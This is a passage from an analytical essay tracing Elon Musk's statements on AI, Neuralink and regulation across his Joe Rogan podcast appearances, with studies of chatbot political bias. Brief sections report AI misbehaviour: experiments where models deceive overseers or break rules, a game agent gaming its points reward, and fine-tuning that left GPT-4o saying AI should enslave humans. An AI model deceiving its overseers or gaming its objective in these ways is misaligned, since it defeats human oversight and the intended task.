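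However, the cortex serves the limbic system for reasons beyond the fast connection between them. The two evolved together in one body, and neither can survive or reproduce without the other. A company would train and update an AI layer, and would probably run much of it on its own computers. Whether the layer served its user would depend on the goals that training gave it. Giving it the right goals is the alignment problem, so merging depends on a solution to the problem Musk hoped it would solve. An aligned AI would be fairly safe to use through a phone, but a high-bandwidth implant would give a misaligned one direct access to its user's brain.

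Merging also wouldn't stop anyone from building a separate AI, which might well outperform the merged ones because it wouldn't have to wait for a person's approval. Musk had warned the governors in 2017 that competitors would crush any company that held back, and the same pressure would apply here. Even if everyone merged, billions of people would still want incompatible things, and Musk didn't explain how to combine their wishes. He had also just told Rogan that people would probably use AI as a weapon against each other, and merging would make those people more capable without resolving their disagreements.

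### What he forecast and what Neuralink did

In episode #1470, Musk gave Rogan several dates but hedged most of them. He said, for instance, that Neuralink had "a shot" at putting an implant in a person within a year and restoring some lost function.

| Forecast on 7 May 2020 | Implied date | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First implant in a person in "less than a year" | By May 2021 | January 2024 |
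| No need to talk, in the "best case scenario" | 2025 | Missed |
| No need to talk, when "10 years is more like it" | 2030 | Still open |
| An interface with almost all the brain's neurons | About 2045 | Still open |

The first implant came more than two and a half years later than Musk had predicted. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not approve a human trial until May 2023. Musk announced the operation in January 2024 and said in February that the patient could move a mouse cursor. Fortune (2024) argued that the claim needed more proof than a passing comment from him, but also warned readers not to assume that everything he said was a lie. Better evidence came in March, when the patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, played chess with the implant on a live stream. He later discussed it on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Musk was right that an implant could restore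 something a patient had lost.

Neuralink measured Arbaugh's cursor control in bits per second, the unit Musk had used with Rogan. In May 2024 it reported that he had reached 8, against about 10 for its own engineers using a mouse. In the weeks after surgery, some of the implant's threads had pulled out of his brain, which left fewer working electrodes and slowed him down. Neuralink then improved the software that interpreted the signals, and he became faster than he had been before the threads moved. That fits Jiang's view that the number of electrodes and the useful rate don't rise together. The implant helped Arbaugh a great deal, but his rate was still far below a gigabit per second.

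Musk's forecast about speech is further from coming true, and it looks very unlikely to do so by 2030, his ten-year date. Academic researchers have made progress for people who can't speak, and in 2023 one team decoded a patient's attempted speech at 62 words a minute. But that patient was still trying to say words, whereas Musk had told Rogan that people would exchange ideas without them and keep talking only "for sentimental reasons". In July 2026 Jiang still listed poor long-term stability, weak signals and limited coverage of the brain among the practical problems, and treated frictionless thought transfer as a distant goal.

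The 2045 forecast is even more ambitious. Arbaugh's implant had 1,024 electrodes, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. At one electrode per neuron, the number of electrodes would have to double roughly every ten months from 2024 to 2045. Musk warned that it would take something like "version 10" of the device before people could truly merge with AI, and that the early versions would only treat brain injuries. But he had rejected ordinary regulation in 2018 because he thought ten years was too long to wait once AI became dangerous, even though merging with AI would take twenty-five. The dates he later gave Rogan for AI overtaking people are also well before 2045.

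### Back to regulation in February 2021

By his third appearance, #1609, Musk was arguing for regulation again. The fullest quotations are in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Elon Musk Talks Auto Safety and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, an undated article that gives no episode number. It very likely describes #1609, because it reports a conversation of three and a half hours, which matches the length Tesla North (2021) gave for that episode and is much longer than either of his earlier visits. The article is a good guide to what Musk said about oversight, but the reporter selected the remarks, so he may have said more about AI that it leaves out.

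When Rogan said he was worried about AI, Musk replied that there should be "a regulatory agency like the FAA" or the FDA. This proposal was stronger than the committee he had described to Rogan in 2018, whose first task was to understand the field. The FAA certifies aircraft designs and the FDA approves new drugs before companies can sell them, so an AI regulator on that model could keep a product off the market.

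Rogan doubted that a government agency could do the job. In 2018 he had suggested that companies could agree among themselves, and Musk now had a better answer to that idea. He accepted that government agencies had many times been captured, meaning that they began to serve the industry they oversaw, but he thought this more likely with a body run by the industry. He said "the inmates are running the asylum" unless somebody can tell "Facebook, or Google or Tesla" what is not okay, or at least report to the public.

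He compared government to a referee, which should not play in the game. He said there should not be more referees than players, as he thought there were in California, but that having no referee is worse. He repeated the seat-belt story from 2018, this time saying carmakers had resisted for ten to twenty years. He expected companies to take risks because a firm close to bankruptcy decides that cutting one corner will be fine, "and then, somebody dies".

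Rogan still feared that regulators would act too late. Musk agreed that "significant risk" would remain even with an agency, but said the good outweighed the bad. He still held this position in November 2023, when he told Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that regulation would be annoying but that a referee was a good thing (Seal, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI regulation 'will be annoying'*).

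Musk had already dealt with the kind of regulator he was proposing. In 2020 he told Rogan that FDA approval for Neuralink would take time, and the agency rejected the company's first application for a human trial, according to Reuters, over concerns that included the battery and the risk of the wires moving inside the brain. Some of Arbaugh's threads later did move. The delay helped make Musk's forecast wrong, but it also showed why he might want an outside body to check a dangerous technology before people used it. A regulator could also deal with AI that nobody had merged with, which Neuralink could not.

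### "Mind virus" before it was about AI

Musk also used the phrase "mind virus" in #1470, more than three years before he used it on the podcast in his attacks on "woke" AI. In 2020 he was talking about globalisation. He said countries were no longer isolated enough from one another, so a mind virus could "infect too much of the world". He had some sympathy with opponents of globalisation for that reason and thought people needed "mind viral immunity".

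Rogan assumed Musk meant a computer virus getting into a Neuralink implant through its Bluetooth connection, but Musk said he meant "a concept that infects people's minds". When Rogan suggested cults and fundamentalism, Musk described it as any "wrongheaded idea" that goes viral. He didn't connect it with the political left or with how companies train AI.

Rogan had misunderstood, but he came close to identifying a real difficulty with merging. Musk worried that bad ideas could already spread too easily between countries, yet he hoped to build a technology that would let people share ideas much faster, without putting them into words.

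## October 2023 and the danger of "woke" AI

When Musk returned to the podcast for episode #2054 on 31 October 2023, he still called AI dangerous and still wanted some kind of oversight. But he now said the biggest danger was that programmers would give AI the wrong values, by which he meant left-wing ones. By then he also had his own AI company, which was days away from releasing its first chatbot.

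### The pause letter and a new company

Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. In December he objected to the chatbot's politics, tweeting that training AI to be "woke", which he said meant training it to lie, was deadly. In February 2023, Mollman reported, he complained that OpenAI, which he had intended as an open counterweight to Google, was now "effectively controlled by Microsoft". Later that month The Information, a technology news site, reported that he had been approaching researchers about starting a rival laboratory.

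Musk's rival company was registered before he signed the best-known appeal to slow AI down. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. A week later, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from Nevada's business registry, gives 9 March as the formation date of X.AI Corp. Musk was its only director, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. In April, Business Insider reported that he had bought about 10,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train large models, for an AI project at Twitter. He officially announced xAI in July, according to Wikipedia.

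| Date in 2023 | Event | Days from the letter's date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Musk incorporates X.AI Corp. | 13 before |
| 22 March | Date on the pause letter | 0 |
| 11 April | Business Insider reports the chip purchase | 20 after |
| 12 July | Musk announces xAI | 112 after |
| 31 October | Episode #2054 | 223 after |

Musk didn't break the letter's terms, though this looks like hypocrisy. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the letter asked for a halt only to the training of models larger than GPT-4, not to all AI research. xAI was less than two weeks old at the time and had no such model. Its first model, Grok-1, released in early November, scored below GPT-4 on the benchmarks xAI itself published. But a pause on those terms would have held OpenAI back while leaving Musk free to catch up.

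In an interview reposted by the newsletter AIPressRoom, one supporter of the pause said Musk obviously wanted it but felt that without one "he has to also stay in the game". The supporter argued, much as Musk had argued to the governors in 2017, that only governments could make a pause happen.

Musk gave the letter little weight and signed it expecting it to fail. *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) quotes his remark from June, and he told Rogan much the same in October, adding that someone else had written the letter. It was still the plainest request to slow AI he had ever signed. He seems to have been more serious about a regulator. In March he told Tesla's investors that "some kind of, like, regulatory authority" should oversee AI, and in April he welcomed a plan by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, to prepare AI legislation.

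### What Musk told Rogan

*Joe Rogan and Elon Musk podcast #2054* (matijagrcic, 2023), a transcript on the code-sharing site GitHub, is a poor guide to the episode. It comes from a YouTuber's reaction video, so it omits parts of the conversation and mixes in the YouTuber's comments, with no speaker names. For instance, after Rogan marvels that Tesla's Cybertruck weighs 7,000 pounds, the next remark, about a tax deduction, is the YouTuber's.

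Press reports are safer. The Press Association's *Elon Musk: AI could pose existential risk if it becomes 'anti-human'* (2023), which the British radio station LBC carried, has the fullest quotations on AI. The Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence* (2023), an article from the business site TheStreet, adds several more.

Musk's argument about AI closely resembles his explanation for buying Twitter. He told Rogan he had worried that the network was "having a corrosive effect on civilization", according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk Gives Bizarre Reason He Bought Twitter When Asked By Rogan*. He called the streets around its San Francisco headquarters "a zombie apocalypse" and blamed the city's philosophy. He said this philosophy would normally have stayed local, but Twitter had given it "an information technology weapon" for spreading "what is essentially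 a mind virus" to the rest of the world. In 2020 he had used "mind virus" for any wrong-headed idea that goes viral, but in 2023 he meant this philosophy in particular.

Rogan compared this mind virus to a death cult. "That is exactly right," Musk replied, and called its followers "extinctionists", according to NBC DFW's *Elon Musk told Joe Rogan he bought Twitter*. As in 2018, some of the most dramatic language was Rogan's. NBC DFW also reported that Musk had tried to back out of the purchase in 2022 and completed it only after Twitter sued him, so saving civilisation was probably not his only reason for buying it.

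Musk thought the same philosophy could kill everyone if it shaped AI. He said that anyone who starts thinking humans are bad will naturally conclude that "humans should die out" (The Star, *Elon Musk warns AI could lead to human extinction*, 2023). If people like that program an AI, he said, "its utility function will be the extinction of humanity". A utility function assigns a score to every possible outcome, and a system built around one looks for the actions that lead to the highest score.

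Musk's example of an extinctionist was Les Knight, founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whom the New York Times had profiled the year before. Musk said Knight's view was that the world has eight billion people and "it would be better if there are none". He said an AI could reach the same conclusion and "engineer that outcome". He also claimed that Knight's philosophy was prevalent in San Francisco and that some people at technology companies shared it.

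Musk also thought companies could teach an AI to seek human extinction without intending to. He said this could happen if they implicitly gave it the "values that have led to the destruction of downtown San Francisco". He called this the "biggest danger" of AI.

As evidence that the process had begun, Musk said ChatGPT was "pretty woke" because it would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not one praising Donald Trump. Rogan thought it was "a little sketchy". Chinook Observer, however, reported that Musk was citing a March post by the psychologist Jordan Peterson in which ChatGPT wrote about both men but was negative about Trump. Both accounts may be accurate, since a chatbot's answers vary between attempts and model versions.

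Despite these warnings, Musk's forecast was optimistic. He said the most likely result of AI was "a good outcome, but it is not for sure". In 2018 he had told Rogan only that AI could be terrible or great.

He was vaguer about policy than he had been in February 2021, when he wanted an agency like the FAA. Asked what he hoped the coming AI summit in Britain would achieve, he said he didn't know and suggested "some kind of some regulatory oversight". He said the law doesn't let people build a nuclear bomb in their back yard, and that AI was "maybe more dangerous than a nuclear bomb". The same week, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

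### The same week at Bletchley Park

Hours after the recording, Musk flew to Britain for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. There he called AI "one of the biggest threats" to humans because, for the first time, people faced something far more intelligent than themselves. "It's not clear to me if we can control such a thing," he added, according to City AM's *Elon Musk says AI one of the 'biggest threats' to humanity*, though he thought people could "aspire to guide it". This was less certain than his 2018 line that "we will not control it", but the worry was the same, and it didn't depend on the programmers' politics.

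His proposal was also an old one. He told reporters he wanted a "third-party referee" that could watch the leading companies and "at least sound the alarm" (Reuters, *AI summit wants to establish a 'third-party referee' to spot risks*, 2023). He told the Press Association that insight had to come before oversight, the same sequence he had described to Rogan in 2018. But he now expected officials to write the rules "in concert with the AI companies", after asking all of them what they thought was fair. In 2021 he had told Rogan that an industry overseeing itself was like inmates running the asylum. Consulting companies doesn't put them in charge, but the new proposal was clearly milder. A referee who can only sound an alarm is also weak protection against something worse than a nuclear bomb.

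On the second evening, Musk discussed AI in public with Rishi Sunak. Skeptic's *Are Governments Prepared to Keep AI Safe?* has a lightly edited transcript, in which Musk doesn't mention "woke" AI. He told Sunak that AI was becoming at least five times, perhaps ten times, more capable each year, and that governments weren't used to moving that fast. He thought a body with insight into the companies could achieve a lot by alerting the public, even without firm rules or enforcement power. Sunak said, "Hopefully we can do better than that."

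Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, is roughly the referee Musk described. It tests advanced models with the companies' cooperation but cannot stop their release.

Musk also answered the objection about China that Martin Ford had raised against him in 2017. He said it was the argument he heard most often against any control of AI, but that he had made AI safety his main subject with China's leaders in 2023 and they had taken it seriously. He thought safety rules would be "pointless" without China. China and 27 other countries signed the summit's declaration. It included a warning of "catastrophic" harm, Seal reported, but put no limits on anyone's AI.

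None of the critics reporters quoted that week directly answered the argument about extinctionists. The Star said few people shared Musk's interpretation of the threat, but the experts in its article were discussing doomsday fears in general. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, didn't want "speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions" to crowd out more immediate problems. Aidan Gomez, who founded the AI company Cohere, called the Terminator scenario "kind of sci-fi" and preferred to work on concrete near-term policy.

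The Chinook Observer quoted two researchers who had spoken months earlier. In the summer, Sasha Luccioni had criticised Musk's idea that a curious AI would spare people because it found them interesting, saying that models can't be curious because they aren't sentient. In September, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Biden White House's AI Bill of Rights, said, "There's no science in X risk", meaning existential risk. In this view, the harms that mattered were existing ones, such as discrimination by algorithms.

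Venkatasubramanian's remark has held up poorly, because researchers have since run many experiments in which models deceive the people overseeing them or break rules to reach a goal. These experiments don't prove that AI will cause a catastrophe, but they have made part of the question testable. They also don't support the idea that left-wing politics causes such behaviour.

### An AI that takes its goal literally

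Musk's argument to Rogan combined two claims. The first was that a powerful AI might pursue a badly chosen goal to a terrible end. AI safety researchers had worried about this for many years, and they call such a goal misspecified. The second was that "woke" values amount to such a goal, and Musk offered much less support for this claim.

Suppose N people each do d units of damage to the environment, and someone tells a powerful AI to minimise the total, N × d. The AI could bring the total to zero either by stopping the damage each person does (d = 0) or by getting rid of everyone (N = 0). The instruction doesn't rule out the second option, which might be easier.

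Now let each human life count for w units of good. The score to maximise becomes

wN − dN = (w − d)N.

If w is larger than d, a world with more people scores higher. If w is smaller, the highest score comes from a world with no people. So the goal is deadly because it leaves out the value of human life or counts it for too little. Concern for the environment is neither enough to produce that result nor necessary for it.

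Musk had earlier given an example involving an investment fund rather than environmentalists. In a clip from *Lo and Behold*, a documentary by Werner Herzog, he said the biggest risk was that AI would follow the will of the people who set its utility function, not that it would develop "a will of its own" (Fortune, 2016). Even a benign intention could turn out badly if they hadn't thought it through. He imagined a fund that told its AI only to maximise the value of its portfolio. The AI might bet against consumer companies, buy shares in arms makers and start a war.

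Real systems have made the same kind of mistake on a small scale. In 2016 OpenAI, which Musk then co-chaired, described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hitting the same targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, kept crashing into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher than human players.

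Chatbots fit this picture less well, because nobody writes a utility function for them. Companies train a model to predict enormous amounts of text, then adjust it, partly by having people rate its answers. Musk knew this and told Sunak that a model was "a gigantic file of inscrutable numbers" that nobody could read to see what it would do. That makes it harder for an extinctionist programmer to install a goal on purpose, but also harder for anyone else to notice a bad goal that arose by accident.

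An experiment published in 2025 suggests that Musk's fear of "implicit" programming was reasonable. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, some of its answers said that AI should enslave humans, an opinion it hadn't been trained on. Narrow training can therefore make a model hostile to people in general, much as Musk warned, though the cause here was insecure code rather than anyone's politics.

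### From left-wing values to extinction

The argument about extinctionists differs a lot from what Musk told Rogan in 2018. At that time he expected AI to escape control no matter who built it, and he suggested that it might harm people because it cared about them as little as people care about chimpanzees. In 2023 he described an AI that would do harm because it kept the values its makers had given it, which is more human influence than he had thought possible five years earlier.

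The two accounts are compatible. If people will eventually lose control of AI, its values at that moment matter a great deal, because nobody will be able to correct them later. But the accounts imply different remedies. If every powerful AI is dangerous, everyone should slow down, whereas if the danger comes from AI with the wrong values, people with the right values should build it first. The second conclusion suited Musk, who owned a new AI company.

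Knight is weak evidence for Musk's warning. He wants people to stop having children voluntarily, as his movement's name makes clear, and has never advocated engineering human extinction, with AI or otherwise. The words Musk attributed to him also look like a paraphrase of the New York Times headline, which said that Earth had eight billion humans and that this man wished there were none.

Musk gave no figures for how many people in San Francisco held this philosophy. A much milder form of it is fairly common. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, about a quarter of childless Americans under 50 who didn't expect to have children gave concern for the environment as a major reason. But deciding not to have a child is very different from wishing that nobody existed, and many people who decide against it worry about the life the child would have. Most environmental campaigners also defend the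 climate partly for the sake of future generations.

Downtown San Francisco was in trouble. More than 800 people died of accidental drug overdoses in the city in 2023, a record, and many offices had stood empty since the pandemic. Left-wing policies on drugs and policing may have made things worse. Fentanyl, high rents and remote work also did, and those are hard to trace to one philosophy. Even if Musk was entirely right about the causes, he would have shown that some well-meaning policies failed badly, not that the people behind them thought humans should die out. Such a failure resembles a misspecified goal, which produces results nobody wanted.

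He also switched between the danger of extinctionists deliberately building an AI to pursue their goals and the danger of ordinary progressives accidentally building one that turns against people. The same accident could happen to a conservative company or to xAI. For example, an AI whose only goal was to end crime could eliminate people as the surest way to do it. Choosing builders with better politics would help only with the danger of someone building a harmful AI on purpose.

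Musk's old argument with Larry Page was better evidence that influential people in AI might not care enough about human survival. Page had called him a "specist" for taking the side of humans. Page's view comes from enthusiasm for technology rather than environmentalism, and it doesn't depend on a person's opinion of San Francisco.

### Whether chatbots lean left

Musk's claim that ChatGPT leaned left was much better supported. In *The Political Ideology of Conversational AI*, posted in January 2023, Jochen Hartmann, Jasper Schwenzow and Maximilian Witte gave ChatGPT 630 political statements, mostly from websites that help German and Dutch voters choose a party. Its answers were closest to those of the Greens in both countries.

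That August, Fabio Motoki and colleagues published another test in *More Human than Human*. They asked ChatGPT to answer a political questionnaire as itself, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican, and repeated each version 100 times because the answers varied. The answers it gave as itself were much closer to those it gave as a Democrat than to those it gave as a Republican. They also found leanings towards Labour in Britain and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in Brazil.

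Chatbots from other companies showed the same pattern. For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 chatbots, and most scored left of centre on most tests. Models trained only to predict text scored near the centre on average, although their answers were often too incoherent to mean much. This suggests that much of the lean comes from the later stage of training, in which companies shape how a chatbot answers. Companies could introduce a lean unintentionally at this stage, because the people who write or rate the example answers have their own opinions. In February 2023 OpenAI said that under its guidelines reviewers should not favour any political group, and called any biases that appeared anyway "bugs, not features".

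Questionnaires are a crude way to measure a chatbot's political leanings, partly because few people use a chatbot by asking it to agree or disagree with a slogan. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models often gave different answers when they could reply freely instead of choosing from a list, and that small changes in wording also affected the result.

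Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall avoided the problem in 2025 by asking more than 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On most questions, respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left, and both Democrats and Republicans saw the slant. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, respondents found the answers less slanted.

So Musk was right that the models lean left, and his complaint about the poems was fair. Google's Gemini image generator gave him another example in February 2024, when it produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. But the tests of political lean mostly cover issues such as taxes, abortion and immigration. A model can favour higher taxes or refuse to praise Trump without placing any less value on human life, and none of these researchers found that models further to the left were more willing to accept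 human extinction.

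## Grok in the studio, with odds and dates, November 2024 to February 2025

Musk offered Grok as the alternative to left-leaning chatbots, and he tried it out with Rogan in each of his next two appearances. Episode #2223 came out on 4 November 2024, the day before the presidential election, and was mostly about the campaign. By #2281, on 28 February 2025, Musk was advising President Trump and talked mainly about government waste. AI took up a small part of both conversations, but Musk now gave odds that it would turn out well and dates by which it would overtake people, neither of which he had given Rogan in 2018.

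### A roast and a tour of Fort Knox

In episode #2223, Rogan asked what Musk was planning for Grok on X. Musk said xAI had trained it on "everything", meaning the internet, books and anything else in digital form, and that it was allowed to be funny. One of them then described Grok as "essentially very similar" to ChatGPT, but without "the woke parameters". Speak AI's *#2223*, a machine transcript, attributes this remark to Rogan, while the transcript published with *Elon Musk Explains How Neuralink Will Save Humans From The AI Apocalypse!* attributes it to Musk.

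Rogan is more likely to have said this. The sentence begins with "So", as an interviewer's summary often does, and the second transcript has bad speaker labels. It attributes to Musk a remark about the software maker John McAfee, "we had him on the podcast", which only the host could say. Musk didn't dispute the description, though, and immediately went on to criticise Google's Gemini.

Musk wanted a future in which "comedy is legal", so he suggested that Grok roast something. Rogan chose transgender women competing in women's swimming. Grok produced a mild pun about getting wet. Musk told Rogan to ask for something "way more vulgar" with "forbidden words", and Grok replied that it was still "quite the gentlemanly AI". Its next attempt was crude, but it mocked the people complaining about the swimmers, comparing them to "a bunch of Karens at a community pool". One of the men remarked, "It's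 going woke." The transcripts again differ on which one, but it was probably Rogan. Musk concluded that Grok needed work. It mocked the swimmers only after a new prompt specified whom to mock, and even then the two men thought it was "dancing around" the subject.

A few failed jokes are weak evidence of political bias. The early prompts gave Grok a subject but no side, and when a prompt did give it a side, Grok took it. But the demonstration is evidence against the idea that a company can make a chatbot neutral by leaving out the "woke parameters". Parameters are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and a model's politics are not confined to any neat block of them. xAI had trained Grok on much the same text as its rivals. Musk himself had blamed that text in December 2023, when Jordan Peterson complained that Grok was nearly as woke as ChatGPT and Musk replied that the internet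 was "overrun with woke nonsense".

During the roast, Musk also told Rogan that Grok was supposed to carry out any legal request. This rule has little to do with truth, since a chatbot that follows it will argue for a falsehood as readily as for a fact if a user asks. The rule also fits badly with Musk's 2018 warning that people would use AI against each other, because it is legal in the United States to ask how a dangerous virus spreads or how to write propaganda that works.

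By #2281, xAI had released the "unhinged" mode that Musk had said Grok needed, and the episode opened with it. Sportskeeda's *Joe Rogan and Elon Musk start off JRE episode having a laugh* described Grok talking in a female voice from Musk's phone. Rogan called this "sexy mode" and complained that they had asked for a tour of Fort Knox but Grok kept flirting and looking for places "to sneak off to". Musk also had Rogan ask whether all the gold was still there, referring to a fringe theory that it had been stolen. NBC Miami's *Elon Musk takes familiar fraud, waste claims to Joe Rogan* reported that Grok swore and asked whether he was a conspiracy theorist. Both men laughed at the reply, which was sensibly skeptical but gave no evidence about the gold.

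Grok was too polite for Musk's joke in the first demonstration and, less than four months later, flirted instead of answering Rogan's question. Both times, Musk and Rogan were checking whether it would shock them, which did little to test its accuracy. Accuracy was more relevant to Musk's claim that Grok was "at least aspirationally" a truth-seeking AI.

### What Gemini answered about Caitlyn Jenner

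Musk's favourite evidence against Google was an answer from its Gemini chatbot about Caitlyn Jenner, the Olympic champion who came out as a transgender woman in 2015. He told Rogan in #2223 that when people asked Gemini which was worse, global thermonuclear war or misgendering Jenner (referring to her as a man), it answered misgendering. He added that Jenner herself had called that insane.

An X user called The Rabbit Hole had actually asked Gemini whether it was okay to misgender Caitlyn Jenner "to stop a nuclear apocalypse", and posted the exchange on 24 February 2024. The New American, a partisan conservative magazine, reproduced it. Gemini's reply began, "No, one should not misgender Caitlyn Jenner to prevent a nuclear apocalypse." Pinkvilla's *Elon Musk Attacks Google Over Gemini AI's Response On Misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* quoted more of the reply, in which Gemini called the question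 "complex", said there was "no easy answer" and started listing considerations on each side. A.Team's *Gemini's Mishaps Were Years in the Making* reported that Jenner also answered the question, with one word, "Yes".

Gemini's answer was absurd. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that some of Gemini's responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable", according to Fortune (2024). Musk still changed the story in an important way, because Gemini had applied an absolute rule against a trivial offence but hadn't ranked the offence as worse than a nuclear war. Whether an act is permissible is separate from which of two outcomes is worse. Someone who believes that torture is always wrong may refuse to torture one person to save a city, and still agree that losing the city would be far worse.

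The change matters because Musk built a safety argument on his version. In #2281 he told Rogan that an AI programmed to think misgendering was the worst possible thing might "annihilate all humans" to make sure it never happened again, according to Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #2281*. This is the misspecified goal from 2023 with a new example. The argument assumes that the AI is trying to reduce misgendering worldwide to zero.

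Gemini's answer fits a different kind of AI, one that follows the rule "do not misgender anyone" whatever the consequences. Such an AI has no reason to kill people to stop them from misgendering each other, because the rule covers only its own conduct. It would probably fail by allowing a disaster that a small wrong could prevent. That would also be dangerous in a powerful system, but the fix would be to teach the AI when its rules should give way, whereas an AI that minimises a total needs a better goal.

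Grok had the same problem. When Robert Graham, a technology expert, asked it the question in February 2024, it answered that one should not misgender Jenner "to stop a nuclear apocalypse or for any other reason", the Daily Dot reported. A.Team noted that ChatGPT gave similar answers. By October 2025, in #2404, Musk was naming ChatGPT as well as Gemini in the story. He had some basis for adding it, though again the known answers were to the original question, not his version. When he told the story in #2223, just before demonstrating Grok, he didn't mention that his own chatbot had given the same kind of answer.

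Grok's answer also weakens Musk's explanation. The Week's *Elon Musk slams Google over Gemini AI's answer on misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* (2024) reported his view that AI mirrors the mistakes of its creators. The Daily Dot reported that, after a call with a Google executive, he doubted the company's "woke bureaucratic blob" could fix Gemini unless it fired the people responsible. By that reasoning, Grok's answer mirrored Musk's own mistakes. More likely, all three chatbots had learned the same reflex from similar text and similar training in politeness. xAI had already admitted in December 2023 that Grok had picked up some of ChatGPT's output from the web.

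### An 80% chance of a good outcome

Musk first gave Rogan odds in an answer about jobs. Near the end of #2223, Rogan asked what would happen to people who lost their income and sense of purpose to automation. Musk said this was "still pretty far in the future". He wondered how people would find meaning if computers and robots could do everything better, then put a good outcome at "80% likely", "maybe 90". Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #2223* reports the same range. Musk didn't say what the remaining 10 to 20% covered. Given the question, he could have meant mass unemployment and despair as easily as extinction.

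A few minutes later Rogan asked how likely humanity was to ruin everything, and suggested 50%. Musk did not mention AI in his answer. He doubted that civilisation would be "totally destroyed" without a massive nuclear war, and cited a rough estimate by the physicist Stephen Hawking of at least a 1% chance of annihilation each century. He thought there was a "much bigger chance" of civilisation becoming less capable than it is today, as happened to the Egyptians and the Romans. He guessed that technology would probably be better in a hundred years than it is now, but wasn't sure that any estimate over so long a period meant anything.

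Musk was much less careful in episode #2281. Rogan had asked whether AI might solve engineering problems such as heat shields for spacecraft. Musk said a good outcome was 80% likely, with "only 20% chance of annihilation", according to Sportskeeda's *Executes you if you misgender someone*. He said it would be "super awesome or super bad" and, according to Musk Wiki, added, "It's not going to be something in the middle."

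Musk's figures, 80% for an awesome outcome and 20% for annihilation, already add up to 100%, yet he immediately described a third outcome, an all-powerful "woke nanny AI" that "executes you if you misgender someone". Most people could survive under such an AI by obeying it, though miserably, so this outcome is neither awesome nor annihilation. The figures would still work if "annihilation" loosely meant any existential catastrophe, since that would include permanent oppression by a machine. The 20% would then cover both extinction and the nanny AI, but Musk gave no hint of how to divide it between them.

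That doesn't work for wars fought with AI, which in 2018 he had called the most likely danger on the way to "serious AI". A war in which autonomous weapons killed ten million people would be one of the worst events in history, but humanity would recover from it. A country that lost its power grid to an AI-assisted attack would recover too. Musk ruled out outcomes like these, along with the less capable civilisation that in November he had thought much more likely than total destruction. He didn't explain to Rogan why he now excluded them.

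AI experts and forecasters disagree widely about the level of risk from AI, but both think that most of the catastrophes it might cause would fall somewhere in the middle, leaving survivors. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and a 12% chance that it would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on short-term questions, gave 0.38% and about 2%.

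Musk gave similar odds on other occasions, but they weren't always odds of the same thing.

| Date | Occasion | Chance of a bad outcome | What "bad" meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Abundance Summit, California | About 10 or 20% | AI ends humanity |
| October 2024 | Investment conference, Riyadh | 10 to 20% | It "goes bad" |
| November 2024 | #2223 | 10 to 20%, by implication | Not stated |
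| February 2025 | #2281 | 20% | Annihilation |

At the Abundance Summit, Musk said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who later won a Nobel Prize in Physics, and his figure may well have come from Hinton. In Riyadh he said the cup was 80% full, as New Atlas reported. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 he gave no number, but said that AI would "most likely" be good and that if it turned out badly he would still want to be alive to see it (Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

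Researchers generally give lower odds than Musk did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The averages were higher, from about 14% to 19%, because a minority gave very large numbers. Musk's estimate was therefore well above the median and slightly above the average. Like him, most respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But Musk left no room for outcomes in between, whereas respondents asked to spread their probability over five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, put most of it on the middle three.

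Musk didn't tell Rogan how he had arrived at a 20% chance of annihilation or what period it covered, and nobody can check the figure against a track record. He introduced it with "only", but 20% is a very large chance of everyone on Earth dying. It is slightly higher than the chance of dying from a single pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, which is 1 in 6, or about 17%, with one bullet in six chambers. In #2223, Musk and Rogan had been appalled by a story about McAfee playing the game in front of a reporter.

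In 2018 Musk had given a danger of this kind as his reason for wanting a regulator. He used the word "existential" in episode #2223, but about free speech. He also told Rogan, while talking about bureaucracy in general, that moving people out of productive work and into government "as regulators" was a bad thing. When the subject turned to AI, he didn't ask for a regulator or oppose one.

### Dates for AI overtaking people

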